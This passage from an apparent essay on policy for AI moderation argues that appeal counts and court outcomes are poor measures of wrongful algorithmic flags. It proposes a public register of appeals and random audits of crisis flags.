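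Court records have the same problem. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with one of 11 who obtained none. This gap is a weaker argument for access to evidence than it appears, because Stewart cautions that it almost certainly reflects which cases get that far. People with weak claims may never sue, and those who can't find any evidence may give up before reaching court.

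Anthropic publishes counts of appeals against account bans, but these are a poor guide to how appeals against crisis flags would go. A banned user will almost certainly notice the ban and, having lost the whole service, has a reason to appeal, while a flagged user may not know about the flag or have a reason to contest it. Appeal counts also miss some mistaken bans, since some people banned by mistake will move to another chatbot instead of appealing.

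Appeal figures would be worth publishing. They could show how long users waited, which kinds of flags reviewers reversed most often and whether the company changed anything in response. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow. Entries for crisis flags would have to leave out what users wrote, but an entry such as "42 flags on fiction reversed; classifier now reads chapter headings" would identify nobody, and novelists who read it would have reason to appeal their own flags.

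The company would still need to review a random sample of flags to learn how many were wrong. If reviewers found that 60% of the sampled flags were wrong but users had appealed only 6% of all flags, the low number of appeals would not be evidence that the other users were satisfied.
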